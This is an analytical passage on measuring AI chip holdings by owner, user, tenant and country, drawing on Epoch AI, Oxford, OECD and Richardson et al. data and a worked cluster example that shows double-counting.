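OpenAI's position changes most between counting chips by owner and counting them by user. It owns very little of the hardware it uses, but it was probably the largest user, with 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips. Google DeepMind, by contrast, gets only part of its parent company's chips. The parent owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, but about half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems.

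The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the world's working chips if installation takes one quarter and 51 percent if it takes two. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably had less than half, but that conclusion depends on the assumed installation time.

OpenAI's figure starts from its own statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90 percent chance that this means IT power and a 10 percent chance that it includes cooling and other overheads. The method then spreads the power over the NVIDIA models on sale as OpenAI expanded. A second method divides spending by price, as in this estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024, when it was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour:

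$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) = about 210,000 H100-equivalents

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from electrical power. Anthropic's figure is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, or 74 percent of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. The same proportion of computing power would be about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of the interval. However, one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 at the time, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the low spending.

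Epoch AI also counts chips differently for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI includes the chips behind these services in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them. It excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers because OpenAI did not pay for them. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25 percent, which would give it up to 1.8 times as much computing power as Anthropic, instead of the 1.5 times in the table.

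### Colossus 1, rented to a competitor

In 2026 xAI rented Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX reported a fee of $1.25 billion a month for this arrangement. The chips stayed in Memphis under the same owner, so the rental does not change estimates of who owns them.

Estimates of who uses chips go out of date sooner than estimates of who owns them, because use can change a great deal without anyone buying or selling a chip. If everything else had stayed as it was at the end of 2025, moving Colossus 1's computing power from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would have cut SpaceXAI's figure from 615,000 to about 315,000 and raised Anthropic's from 1.19 million to about 1.49 million. The agreement's 90-day notice period means the computing power could move back just as fast.

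### Chinese companies

The ownership data group all companies based in China together. Epoch AI estimates that these companies bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents of NVIDIA chips through official channels from 2022 on, and it also attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to them. It separately estimates that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of NVIDIA chips in 2024 and 2025. Official purchases and smuggling together put the estimated total of NVIDIA chips in China at 0.7 to 2 million H100-equivalents. Almost all of this nearly threefold range comes from uncertainty about smuggling.

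The data also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In the example cluster, the 904 GPUs that Customer B rents would not count toward the Chinese total, because the operator owns them. The estimates of use also leave out these chips, since they cover only the five American developers. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to limit this kind of renting, so the best ownership figures cannot show whether the rule is working.

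### Three meanings of compute sovereignty

Epoch AI does not estimate how many chips each country hosts. Its list of large data centers gives locations but covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. An earlier data set compares countries, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts that data set's coverage at 10 to 20 percent of the world total as of March 2025. The data set's compilers still think the distribution is broadly representative.

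*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and Aalto University, counts the locations where cloud companies offer AI chips rather than the chips themselves. It covers nine public cloud companies, three American, three Chinese and three European, which together hold about 70 percent of the global market. From the companies' websites, the researchers recorded each cloud region, a cluster of large data centers that customers can choose as a location, and whether it offered AI chips. They then identified the country each region is in, its operator's home country and the home country of the companies that supply its chips.

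ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions offered AI chips. They were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32 countries and breaks down the same 132 regions by the operator's nationality:

| | Regions with AI chips on its territory | Regions with AI chips run by its companies |
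|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 (20%) | 87 (66%) |
| China | 22 (17%) | 39 (30%) |
| European Union (territory) or Europe (companies) | 27 (20%) | 6 (5%) |

The European Union has slightly more regions on its territory than the United States, but it is far behind when regions are counted by the operator's nationality, because foreign companies run at least 21 of its 27. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary on a site for data graphics, attributes over 95 percent of the world's AI accelerators to American chipmakers. The study it summarizes did not count individual chips, so the percentage more likely refers to the regions that offer American ones.

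A country could call itself sovereign because it hosts data centers, because its own companies run them, or because its own companies make the chips. If sovereignty requires both local data centers and domestic operators, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries in the sample qualify. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the most relevant test depends on what a government wants. Attracting foreign-run data centers can make the supply of computing power more secure, but it also uses local land, water and electricity.

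Anyone can repeat the method using public websites. Its main weakness is that it counts a region with a few hundred AI chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out private clusters such as Colossus, government supercomputers, and smaller cloud companies, which may matter a good deal in their home markets.

A count by territory also does not record where the customers are. The Decoder describes start-ups in Kenya, which has no cloud region of this kind, that work at night because foreign capacity is cheaper to rent then. Kenya's total in a count by territory would not include the AI chips these start-ups use.

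### The OECD's measure

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, uses a similar method, described in a working paper by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. *The geography of AI compute*, an OECD publication, gives the results of a 2023 pilot study, which found 187 cloud regions of six companies in 39 economies. Thirteen member countries hosted chips suitable for training large models, and four more hosted chips suitable only for running them. The other members had no public cloud AI chips.

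The OECD now collects its data automatically and counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a cloud region. It puts each zone in a tier according to the best chip on offer there, and Tier 1 means the chip can train models. Tier 1 includes both the A100, released in 2020, and the much faster B300. The data cover seven cloud companies, and the OECD plans to add others, including Oracle, Huawei and CoreWeave.

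The share of a country's zones in each tier, one of the indicators, indicates little about how many chips the country has. Suppose one country has a single zone with a few A100s and another has 40 zones, 20 of which offer thousands of B300s. The first has 100 percent of its zones in Tier 1 and the second has 50 percent. The measure is useful to a company or university that wants to know whether it can rent a training chip in its own country. A government that wants to know how large a model someone could train there needs the number of chips, which the cloud companies do not disclose through these channels.

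### Who operates data centers outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) used investment value as a rough measure of size. They collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data center projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of the value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of the value overall, which the researchers consider probably too low because information on Chinese projects is scarce.

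The 48 percent could also be too low for American companies. The researchers found no operator for projects that made up 36 percent of the value. If all of those had American operators, the American share would be 84 percent, and among projects with a known operator it is already 75 percent:

48 / (100 − 36) = 75 percent

The method limits the figure in other ways. A dollar buys different amounts of computing power in different countries, and some projects may never open. The data end in the third quarter of 2024. The paper also counts a company as an operator if it runs the building or provides the cloud service. Its list of American operators includes Equinix, whose colocation customers control their own servers.

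The study was meant to find out which governments could claim legal authority. A country can normally regulate what happens on its territory and can also regulate its own companies when they act abroad. Both governments can therefore claim authority over an American-run data center in France. Richardson and colleagues add that a legal claim does not amount to control, which depends on the government's ability to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

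### The example cluster counted by owner, tenant and territory

Suppose again that both sites of the example cluster are in Japan and that the operator is American. The same 2,000 GPUs then give three different results:

| Count | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| By owner | Operator 2,000 | Who invested in the chips and can sell them? |
| By tenant | Customer A 600, Customer B 904, unassigned 496 | Who can train a model on them? |
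| By territory | Japan 2,000 | Whose local laws and inspectors apply? |

Tenants matter to a question about investment only as a source of income. The owner's total is misleading for a question about training, because the operator has promised three quarters of its GPUs to others and could use at most 496 itself. Those 496 are hard to assign to anyone, since the on-demand customers may change every hour. The count by territory shows what Japan could inspect or switch off. A full answer about jurisdiction must also include the operator's nationality, because the United States could give the operator orders too.

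Epoch AI's ownership data would probably put the GPUs in its "Other" category, and the Oxford study would exclude them because the operator is not one of its nine companies. Richardson and colleagues might have listed an American-run project in Japan if the press had reported it. None of the three published studies would show that a Chinese company rents 904 of the GPUs.

Adding tenants' figures to owners' figures counts rented chips twice. The operator owns 2,000 GPUs and rents 1,504 of them to A and B, so adding the two figures gives 3,504. Totals by country can also count chips more than once if they mix criteria. The United States has 2,000 GPUs by owner, Japan has 2,000 by territory and China has 904 by the tenant's headquarters, which makes 4,904 for a cluster of 2,000. Similarly, adding Google's 5 million H100-equivalents to Anthropic's 1.19 million would double-count every chip that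 Anthropic rents from Google.

To avoid counting the same GPUs twice, an analyst can list each group once, with separate columns for its owner, tenant and location, and total the GPUs by only one column at a time. This requires the operator's rental records, which researchers working from public sources rarely have.
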